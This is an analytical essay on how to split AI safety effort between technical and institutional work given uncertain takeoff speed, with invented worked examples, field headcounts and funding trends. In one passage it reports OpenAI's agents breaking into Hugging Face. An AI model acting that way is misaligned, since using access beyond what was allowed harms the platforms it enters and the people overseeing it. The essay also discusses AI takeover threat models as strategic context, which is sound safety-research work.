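# Dividing AI safety effort between technical and institutional work when takeoff speed is uncertain

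## The allocation problem, with a worked example

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including the loss of human control or human extinction. Technical work deals with how to train AI systems, test them and understand what goes on inside them. Institutional work deals with what surrounds the systems, such as laws, companies, regulators and professional norms. Money and skilled people are scarce, so somebody has to decide how to divide them between the two.

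That decision seems to depend on takeoff speed. Laws and institutions usually take years to change. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, a regulator proposed today may not exist in time. If the transition takes decades, the regulator could matter more than any research result of the 2020s. Nobody knows which will happen. Researchers have argued about the right division since at least 2014, and much of their disagreement is about which numbers to put into one small calculation.

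### Technical and sociotechnical work

Technical work is research and engineering on AI systems. Institutional work, also called sociotechnical work, deals with the people, organisations, rules and public capacity around them. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen proposals. Three are clearly technical: improving interpretability, or explaining why a model behaves as it does; building evaluation frameworks, which measure what a system can do; and checking reward models, the helper models that score a chatbot's answers while its developer trains it on human preferences. Three others are clearly institutional: designing liability rules that settle who pays when an AI system causes harm; working out what support whistleblowers at AI companies need; and designing decision-making bodies that span countries, with parts that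 resemble a legislature, a court or a citizens' assembly.

The border between technical and institutional work is not sharp. Liability law needs some way to trace a harm to its cause, so Curtis and colleagues count watermarks and audit logs, which engineers have to build, among the tools of a liability regime. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes building law into AI systems, so that legal rules and methods of interpretation steer a system in cases its designers did not foresee. The work is on the system, but the rules and methods come from legislatures and courts. Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses a three-way division instead: safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires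 it). Safety progress is mostly technical and capability restraint is mostly institutional. Risk evaluation needs both measuring tools and somebody with the authority to act on the measurements.

Few people in the debate think that technical work alone is enough. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) defines technical alignment as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions faithfully, and a system can do that while deepening inequality or weakening democracy. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made a similar point in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, arguing that if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, people would start to exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, complained that agendas inside the safety community nevertheless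 commonly revolve around technical alignment. A researcher who works mainly on technical alignment replied under Casper's post that practically every colleague who came to mind also talks about governance and competitive races. The open question is therefore how to divide effort between technical and institutional work.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord measured its speed by how long it takes. They called a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. They also allowed a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which might come before or after AI far exceeds people in almost all areas.

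Timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes them from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after it arrives.

A person can easily expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff. They might think that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers, but that it cannot improve itself at great speed until machines also make the chips and build the factories, which will take years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares this view with a fast-takeoff view in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, which starts from the same date, AI that has automated its own research improves its software so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people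 centuries follow in months, weeks or days.

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold an extreme form of the combination, with human-level AI a few years off and a very long wait before it transforms the real world. The pairing has also had powerful backers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument that an early start with gradual progress is the safest route, and attributes that assumption to OpenAI's strategy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI of roughly human breadth.)

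Earlier arrival does tend to go with faster takeoff, though. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated sooner, so an early takeoff is more likely to be driven by software and to be fast. Second, if each increase in intelligence is hard and expensive, advanced AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Evidence about arrival dates is therefore some evidence about takeoff speed, but an argument that arrival is near doesn't show that takeoff will be fast unless it includes one of these further steps.

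Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed is also disagreement about when takeoff starts. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines tend to forecast a milder kind of AGI, which lengthens the gap between AGI and anything superhuman. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord says it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI.

### Who allocates

AI laboratories decide how many people to hire for safety research and how many for policy, and whether to accept outside rules. Governments fund research, and they alone can pass laws. Philanthropic funders choose between grants. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, who modeled such choices, very roughly divided the $243.5 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to work on AI risk between 2015 and 2022 into $132 million for research and $111 million for influencing how companies and governments develop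 AI. Individuals choose their own careers, often on the advice of people who counsel many others, which is why Ord addresses career advisers and movement builders as well as funders.

These actors face different choices. Forethought's note argues that someone who can start useful work tomorrow probably does most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people) by preparing for arrival around 2027, whereas a funder probably does most by preparing for arrival around 2035. They differ because, if little time remains, trained people are scarce but money is not, and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on projects that do not yet exist. The note is about timelines, but the same reasoning applies to takeoff speed, since a long takeoff also gives a funder time to build up organisations.

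### The sum

The value of a unit of work is the sum, across possible scenarios, of each scenario's probability times what the unit would achieve in it. Forethought calls the second factor leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario turns out to be the real one. The note's scenarios are arrival dates, but the arithmetic is the same for takeoff speeds.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum behaves. A community has 100 units of effort, and takeoff will be either fast or slow. Each extra unit of effort removes less of the risk of catastrophe than the one before, because people do the most useful things first. In this example, the risk removed grows with the square root of effort, so four times the effort does twice as much good. Each kind of work has a coefficient in each world, which is the risk removed by the first unit of effort, in tenths of a percentage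 point. The coefficient for technical work is 3 in the fast world and 1 in the slow one. For institutional work it is 0.5 in the fast world and 3 in the slow one. If the community put everything into technical work, it would remove 3 percentage points of risk in a fast takeoff and 1 point in a slow one. If it put everything into institutional work, it would remove half a point in a fast takeoff and 3 points in a slow one.

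Now write p for the probability of a fast takeoff, and weight the coefficients by it:

A = 3p + 1(1 − p), for technical work

B = 0.5p + 3(1 − p), for institutional work

If t units go to technical work, the community can expect to remove A√t + B√(100 − t). At the best division, shifting a little effort in either direction gains nothing. This happens when t/(100 − t) = A²/B², so the best technical share is A²/(A² + B²).

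| Probability of fast takeoff | A | B | Best technical share | Best technical share if institutional work scores 1.5 in the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 24% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 | 57% | 44% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 87% | 68% |

The last column changes only the institutional coefficient in the fast world, from 0.5 to 1.5. This raises the retained value of institutional work, the share of its worth that survives if takeoff is fast, from a sixth to a half. For someone who is 80% sure of a fast takeoff, the best technical share falls from 87% to 68%. Lowering the probability alone, from 80% to about 59%, would have the same effect. People argue far more about the probability than about retained value, but in this calculation a mistake about retained value can matter as much, and there is little evidence about it.

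The coefficient of 3 for institutions in the slow world can also be challenged. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very capable AI would change the economy and society a great deal before it became superhuman, so current work on policy or institutional change might be irrelevant by the time it mattered. If the coefficient were 1.5, someone who puts only a 20% chance on a fast takeoff should give technical work 54% of the effort instead of 24%.

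Moderate mistakes in the split reduce the benefit only slightly, as long as the split stays away from the extremes. At even odds, the best split, 57 to 43, removes 2.66 percentage points of risk, and an equal split removes 2.65. Putting everything into technical work removes 2.0, a quarter less. Cook found something similar about timelines in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, where small changes in the probability of a short or medium timeline barely changed the best rate of spending. Cook studied how quickly to spend, not what to spend on, so the result supports the point only by analogy.

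### When returns do not diminish

The mixed allocation depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth unit did as much good as the first, every unit should go wherever the weighted coefficient is larger. Technical work is worth 1 + 2p per unit and institutional work 3 − 2.5p, so the break-even probability is 44%. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 43% would then spend everything on institutions, and someone who puts it at 46% would spend everything on technical work. With the higher retained value, the break-even probability is 57%.

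How steeply returns diminish therefore matters, and the published numbers are guesses. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assumed that doubling the money spent on research speeds the growth of useful research by a factor of 1.23, and that the equivalent factor for influence is 1.15. Under the square-root rule the factor would be 1.41, so they assume returns diminish faster than the example does. If both kinds of work in the example follow their research figure, the best technical shares at 20%, 50% and 80% become 30%, 55% and 80%, all closer to an even split. Cook says each of these inputs got at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more.

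There is a reasonable argument that returns increase at first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat while little work exists, steep in the middle, and flat again near certainty. A field on the early flat stretch gains more by concentrating its effort until it reaches the slope. A reader raised a similar curve under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, and the answer was that it looks plausible only if the horizontal axis, the amount of work, is on a logarithmic scale. Each step on such an axis multiplies the work done, so the early steps take little work, and a unit of effort probably counts for more at the left of the curve than in the middle. The reason for using this scale is that we don't know how hard the problem is. If it might need a hundred units of work or a hundred thousand, the first hundred have a fair chance of being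 decisive.

A single person faces a different choice, because one career is too small to change the returns. The best choice depends on how much effort each side already has. Suppose the odds are even, so that A is 2 and B is 1.75, and 80 of the 100 units already go to technical work. One more unit then adds about 0.011 percentage points on the technical side and 0.020 on the institutional side. The newcomer should therefore join the institutional side, even though technical work has the higher coefficient.

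### When each kind of work needs the other

The example adds the two contributions together, which assumes that a gain from one kind of work can replace a gain from the other. That may be wrong. A good safety test and a law requiring companies to show that their models are safe each achieve little without the other.

Cook and Corlouer built this possibility into their model. Their formula for preparedness is (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ), where R is the stock of research, I is the stock of influence, γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well one can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and preparedness is their weighted sum. As ρ falls, a shortage of either one limits preparedness more, until at the extreme the scarcer one alone determines it. With their standard inputs, research and influence each received roughly half of the spending. When they made the two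 perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research because it was cheaper. Their categories do not quite match technical and institutional work, because influence covers personal connections with AI developers as well as policy.

The same is true of the invented example. Suppose success needs both kinds of work in equal measure, so that the risk removed in either world is proportional to √t multiplied by √(100 − t). This product is zero if either kind of work is missing, and largest when t is 50. The probability of a fast takeoff changes how much risk the community can remove, but the best division is even whether that probability is 20%, 50% or 80%. Anyone who thinks the two kinds of work depend on each other this strongly doesn't need to settle the question of takeoff speed to decide how to divide effort.

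The example still makes two simplifications. First, it treats a catastrophe avoided as equally valuable in both worlds. In its note, Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if it does so by 2027, partly because it expects the later takeoff to be slower and to leave institutions time to respond. Applying that estimate to takeoff speed by multiplying both slow-world coefficients by 1.4 lowers the best technical share at even odds from 57% to 47%. Second, the example assumes that nobody's actions can change the probability of a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to that assumption. They think it is reasonable for technical researchers to plan as though takeoff will be fast, but a mistake for people choosing an overall strategy, because their decisions may affect the speed.

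### Which number each position disputes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think today's safety research should aim at fast takeoffs, which in this example would mean raising the 3, the value for what technical work achieves in the fast world. Their reason is neglectedness. A slow takeoff would bring in many new people, who might do hundreds of times as much work as had been done before, so an early unit of work matters most in a fast takeoff, where few others will add to it. If the 3 becomes 10, someone who thinks a fast takeoff is only 20% likely should still give technical work 56% of the effort.

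Others would lower the same number. They favor "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for focusing on the ways a losing player can still win, and put effort into worlds where a good result remains possible. If a fast takeoff is close to hopeless, neither kind of work achieves much in it. With both fast-world coefficients at zero, the best technical share is 10% at every probability of a fast takeoff below 100%. Some people in this group also measure gains in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, instead of percentage points.

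People who put institutions first dispute the probability of a fast takeoff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected fast-takeoff scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. They treat alignment as one part of a broad portfolio, and resilience as the most neglected part. If the probability of a fast takeoff is zero, the best technical share is 10%, the same as for someone who thinks a fast takeoff would be hopeless.

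Ord's more recent work is also about the probability, but it argues for spreading effort and against acting as though the probability were 0 or 1. Ord told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but that broad uncertainty still calls for a balanced portfolio. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That calculation is about when transformative AI arrives, but it also works for takeoff speed. Institutional work that would be worthless in a fast takeoff keeps 80% of its value if the chance of one is 20%, and only 20% if the chance is 80%.

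## The case for preparing for a fast takeoff

A researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still have good reason to prepare for one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued this in 2014, and their argument depends on how many other people will be working on AI safety by the time the work matters.

### The neglectedness argument

If takeoff lasts years or decades, advanced AI would be visibly close for a long time, and concern about its safety would spread from specialists to the public. Cotton-Barratt and Ord could easily imagine safety work receiving as much support as climate work, or more, so they estimated that there would be perhaps hundreds of times more of it. People working during a slow takeoff could also study the systems that worried them, whereas today's research may not help because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make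 safety work several times more valuable. They recognized that extra people cannot speed up research that has to proceed in sequence, but they expected the amount of extra work to outweigh this.

In a fast takeoff few of these people would arrive in time, so an extra unit of work does more good there. How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a slow takeoff brings 300 times as much work as a fast one, and the risk removed grows with the square root of the work done, an extra unit does about 17 times as much good in the fast takeoff. A project that helps only in a fast takeoff is then a better choice than an equally good project that helps only in a slow one whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 5.5%. If returns diminish more steeply, so that each doubling of the work does the same amount of good, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. Both thresholds are low enough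 that someone who puts the chance at 10% should choose the same project as someone who puts it at 60%.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this reasoning to direct technical research, not to overall strategy, which can itself change how likely a fast takeoff is. A researcher who studies a safety method barely changes the odds, but a funder or a laboratory may change them more. Their example was the safety community's heavy focus on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. That focus helped people see the danger of a fast takeoff, but it could also encourage somebody to build such a system. For strategy, they advised pushing for a slow takeoff where possible.

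The argument also doesn't by itself favor technical work over institutional work. It is about which scenario to prepare for, and an emergency plan for a government with eight weeks to respond would be as neglected as any alignment method. The argument supports technical work only if technical work is what still helps when there is little time.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also counted only human researchers. If takeoff is fast because AI has automated AI research, the same systems might also do safety research, and the total would not stay small. That would weaken the argument for doing work in advance that AI could do later, but strengthen the argument for working out now how to check safety research by systems that nobody yet has reason to trust.

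### A different job at each speed

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, argued in a 2022 post that takeoff speed changes the kind of work worth doing as well as its value. In a fast takeoff, the danger does not become much more obvious beforehand than it is now, so the people who already worry about it do most of the alignment research and have to solve the problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the same faults first, and industry does much of the alignment work for its own reasons, so the people who worried early should try to anticipate what industry will miss.

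This weakens the neglectedness argument, because hundreds of times more work matters only if the newcomers work on the same problems. If they crowd into problems with a commercial payoff, a problem without one could stay nearly as neglected in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and anyone who can identify it today has a good reason to work on it. But identifying it is hard because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out, people working early don't know what form the systems will take.

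Two replies to Shlegeris disputed the contrast. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that commercial pressure hides problems even in a slow takeoff. A company has more reason to fix problems its customers notice than to look for ones they don't. If Wentworth is right, industry will miss many problems, and a slow takeoff will leave the early worriers more to do than the number of newcomers suggests. David Krueger replied that people outside this circle were already doing most alignment research. If he is right, the idea that a small group does most of the field's work was out of date in 2022, before any takeoff had begun.

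An incident in 2026 fits part of Shlegeris's account. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood, which relies largely on philanthropic grants, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A visible failure made a company act, and it turned to people who had worried early. The incident is not evidence against Wentworth, who is concerned with failures that go unnoticed.

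### The argument from short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, made a newer version of the case in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay in favor of planning for a wide range of dates. Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines. The comment put the chance of fully automating AI research and development at "maybe 25%" within two and a half years and 50% within five. Greenblatt added that these figures were close to a personal view, and that giving more weight to other experts would widen the spread and push the median somewhat later.

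Greenblatt had reasons besides neglectedness. He thought that short timelines are easier to plan for, since less will have changed by then, and that they are riskier, which makes most kinds of work more valuable. People may also think better about a problem when it feels concrete and close. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, generally without doing much harm there, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. Forethought accepts the points about neglect and risk but thinks that other considerations may cancel them.

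These arguments concern when AI arrives, and only some of them apply to how fast it then improves. The advantages in planning and concreteness do not, because they come from AI arriving soon. A fast takeoff that begins in 2040 is as hard to picture as a slow one that begins then. The argument about risk does apply if fast takeoffs are more dangerous, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord believed, but not so dangerous that nothing helps.

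The best division of effort depends most on how much of its value technical work keeps in a slow takeoff. In the worked example it keeps a third, and the best share of effort for technical work is 24% for someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance. That share would be 44% if technical work kept two thirds of its value, and 59% if it kept all of it.

But a method that still works in a slow takeoff can lose most of its value there, because with hundreds of times more researchers, somebody else would probably have found it anyway. Greenblatt's claim about transfer is in tension with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's premise, because the more help a slow takeoff brings, the less it matters that today's work would still be useful in one.

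The evidence that such preparation transfers well to other scenarios is mostly the judgment of people who do or fund the work. The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that transformative AI may come within a few years, but that most of the work is worth doing even if it comes much later. One team at the foundation plans specifically for arrival within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across possible arrival dates.

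Greenblatt's readers questioned the claim that short-timeline work does little harm. One pointed out that Anthropic and other developers justify their own conduct in a similar way. They argue that powerful AI is coming soon, so careful people should be at the frontier, and then they advance it. If so, acting on an expectation of short timelines has helped to shorten them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had warned of the same problem with takeoff speed. Another reader said Greenblatt's advice was not meant for the companies, and thought their employees had no power to change course. A third answered that people choose to work at these companies and donors choose to fund them.

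Another comment under Ord's essay supports the other half of the claim, that work for long timelines transfers badly. The commenter had seen almost no research reports on problems other than alignment that discuss how to solve them if timelines are short. The commenter concluded that people should put less effort into alignment and more into buying time, since short timelines also make alignment less likely to be solved. Someone can therefore accept the case for preparing for the worst scenario and still choose institutional work.

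### How many people work on AI safety

The argument depends on little safety work being done now. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Some of that growth comes from counting organisations that the earlier estimate had missed.

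McAleese's numbers are rough, intuitive guesses for each organisation, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They include only people who work full time on safety, with 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers thought these figures were low, and McAleese agreed that many more employees may work on safety part of the time. One reader noted that each recount had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the technical count might be 50 to 100% too low. That would put the true number for 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200.

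Krueger's reply to Shlegeris is partly a dispute about this kind of counting. The four large developers on McAleese's list, the three above and Meta, account for about 15% of the technical workers, so industry does not seem to do most of the research. Their share would be far higher if the count included everyone who makes commercial models more reliable or better at following instructions. Whether the field is small or large depends on whether that work addresses the dangers that worry Cotton-Barratt and Ord.

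Even the low count of 600 people weakens the 2014 argument. A reader who knew the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what would have counted as research on extinction risk from AI. Growth from 30 to 600 is a twentyfold increase before any takeoff. Suppose that in 2015 a slow takeoff promised a workforce 300 times larger, or 9,000 people. That is only 15 times larger than 600. With square-root returns, the minimum chance of a fast takeoff that justifies preparing for one therefore rises from 5.5% to about 20%. With more steeply diminishing returns, it rises from 0.3% to about 6%. If safety work eventually grew as large as work on climate change, the multiple would still be very large and the original argument would still mostly hold.

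Safety work also looks more neglected when compared with capabilities research. McAleese's fitted curve shows the technical safety workforce growing by 21% a year, while a reader estimated that the number of people building more capable AI grows by 30 to 40%. The 21% is probably too low, because the method assumes each organisation has always been its current size, which overstates the size of the early field. For instance, the data list 30 safety staff at DeepMind in 2010.

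The ratio of technical to non-technical AI safety workers fell from three to one in 2022 to six to five in 2025. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, three to one is the right division for someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 66%, and six to five is right for someone who puts it at 48%. Nobody chose the actual divisions by such a calculation. But someone who thought in 2022 that institutional work was badly short of people has less reason to think so now, at least by headcount.

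### How much money

Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

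Other funders have followed. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists each funder's giving for 2025 and expected giving for 2026. The entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to one another. Giving by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. The digest doesn't separate technical from institutional grants, but Coefficient Giving's billion is for technical work, security and training, so technical work probably has a larger share of the money than of the people.

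Some of the money for institutional work goes into elections, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* in October, shortly before the US midterms. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI. By mid-October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and the funds that favor AI safety had become a major force, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Spending on both sides makes neglect harder to measure because a campaign for a safety law, unlike technical research, may need more money when its opponents raise some.

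Public concern has also grown, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted it would when advanced AI seemed close. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Attention to AI risk surged within days, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Cotton-Barratt and Ord's prediction was about a slow takeoff, though, and this concern has come early. People it draws into the field now will be there even if takeoff is fast, which narrows the gap between the fast and slow scenarios.

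The new money may even be most plentiful in the scenarios that the argument calls neglected, because much of it comes from the AI companies' success. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic had done so by late November. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asked what would happen if the leading laboratories lost around 80% of their value within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude guessed a 10% chance of such a crash, and that the person who asked Claude would have guessed higher. A crash would probably mean that AI was improving more slowly than investors had hoped, so safety money would fall just as a long timeline and a slow takeoff became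 more likely. One of Chen's respondents thought this might not matter, because funding would be worth much less in such a world.

So far, AI safety funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and it says its main constraint is its own staff time. If McAleese's growth rates held, the field had about 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers in 2026, a quarter more than the year before, while funding roughly tripled. The premise that safety work would be neglected when a fast takeoff began is therefore stronger for someone deciding what to research than for someone deciding what to fund.

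## Playing to your outs, or working on the worlds that can still be saved

The neglectedness argument depends on one more person's work doing some good in a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff would almost certainly end in catastrophe whatever anyone did, preparing for it would be a poor use of effort, however few people were doing so. Some people in AI safety conclude that effort should go to scenarios where it could still change the outcome, even if those scenarios are less likely.

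### From a card game to AI safety

In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing position into a winning one. A Magic: The Gathering player who is far enough behind will lose even if they limit the damage each turn, so they should work out which cards would still allow a win and play as though one of them is coming. That might mean saving the resources that card needs, even when it is tempting to spend them on defense and delay defeat by a turn.

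The idea of playing to your outs entered AI safety in April 2022 as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since about 2003, and his post announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, that its chance of survival was close to zero, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project could add to it by improving the odds even if they stayed terrible. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers could take it as a joke, but Yudkowsky had used the same phrase in discussions in late 2021.

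Jeffrey Ladish replied within about a week in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of its survival, but found the slogan demotivating, partly because it usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. To Ladish, playing to your outs meant following the same strategy, but as a careful player who is still trying to win. The outs could be technical or institutional, and Ladish's examples were alignment methods that might work, very talented people who could do good research, and governance strategies that might buy time and ease the race between AI developers.

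Neither post was about takeoff speed. Applying the idea to takeoff speed requires the further assumption that humanity is more likely to survive a slow takeoff than a fast one.

### The logistic success curve

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, and a 5% chance, which has odds of 1 to 19, has log odds of about −2.9 using natural logarithms. The graph of probability against log odds, called the logistic curve, is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, like the curve in Cook and Corlouer's model.

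Yudkowsky's 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies the curve to a company that builds trading drones under a boss who doesn't take security seriously. An investor hopes that expert advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert answers that tactful advice might make success five times as likely, which would change the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1 and raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The expert adds that a project with a 15% chance would be on the part of the curve where looking for improvements makes sense. The same fivefold improvement in its odds would raise its chance from 15% to 47%.

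In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2022 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect work to move the log odds by a constant amount. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked measuring progress this way. Suppose that humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research ends up above some threshold T. Nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be, so its quality has a probability distribution with mean μ. If the distribution is logistic, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, and has a spread of σ, then:

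Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − T)/σ))

Log odds of success = (μ − T)/σ

More research raises μ, and each unit of quality adds 1/σ to the log odds of survival, wherever the threshold is. A pessimist who thinks the threshold is very high and an optimist who thinks it is low can therefore agree on how much a result helped while disagreeing about whether humanity will survive. In Christiano's example, a great research success cuts one person's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival roughly double in both cases, from 4:1 to 9:1 for the optimist and from 1:99 to 1:49 for the pessimist.

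But the gain in the chance of survival is ten percentage points for the optimist and one for the pessimist. If s is the chance of survival, a small shift in the log odds raises s by about the size of the shift multiplied by s(1 − s). The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1% or 99%.

### Two worlds with different prospects

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow takeoff has a 30% probability and humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving it. A fast takeoff has a 70% probability and humanity would have a 5% chance of surviving it. If a piece of work would improve the log odds by the same small amount in either world, its expected benefit in each is proportional to p·s(1 − s), where p is the probability of that world:

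Slow takeoff: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072

Fast takeoff: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.033

The slow takeoff is less than half as likely as the fast one but deserves about twice the weight. A project that adds 0.1 to the log odds only in a slow takeoff would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.35 points for a project that did the same only in a fast takeoff.

Accounting for the chance of survival in each world can change the best division of effort a great deal. Suppose the coefficients in the earlier worked example (3 and 1 for technical work in a fast and a slow takeoff, 0.5 and 3 for institutional work) now stand for how far the first unit of effort moves the log odds, with the same diminishing returns. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 70% likely and weights the two worlds by probability alone should give technical work 79% of the effort. If the weights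 also reflect the chance of survival, the best share falls to 35%.

| Chance of surviving a fast takeoff | Weight on fast takeoff (slow takeoff is always 0.072) | Best technical share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.033 | 35% |
| 12% | 0.074 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.147 | 76% |
| 90% | 0.063 | 53% |

The result depends heavily on the chance of surviving a fast takeoff. The two worlds deserve equal weight if that chance is just under 12%. If it is 30%, the fast takeoff deserves twice the weight of the slow one. Nobody can estimate this chance well enough to tell 5% from 12%, so two people with nearly the same view of the danger can reasonably reach opposite conclusions. In the last row, a fast takeoff that humanity would probably survive also deserves less weight, because most of the extra effort would be unnecessary.

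The conclusion also reverses if the work moves the log odds more than about 2.2 times as far in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and neglectedness is a reason to expect that it will. In the last section's calculation, an extra unit of work does 17 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. At that ratio, the slow takeoff deserves more weight only if the chance of surviving a fast one is below about 0.6%. With today's larger field, the ratio falls to about 4 and the threshold rises to about 3%, which is still below the 5% in the example. Someone who accepts the neglectedness argument should concentrate on the slow takeoff only if a fast one looks close to hopeless.

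The size of the effort matters too. As work accumulates, further work adds less to the chance of survival in the slow takeoff and more in the fast one. A program that multiplied the odds of survival by five would add about 11 percentage points to the overall chance of survival whichever takeoff it targeted, and a larger program would add more by targeting the fast one. Individuals and small funders therefore have more reason to favor the slow takeoff than a whole field planning together does.

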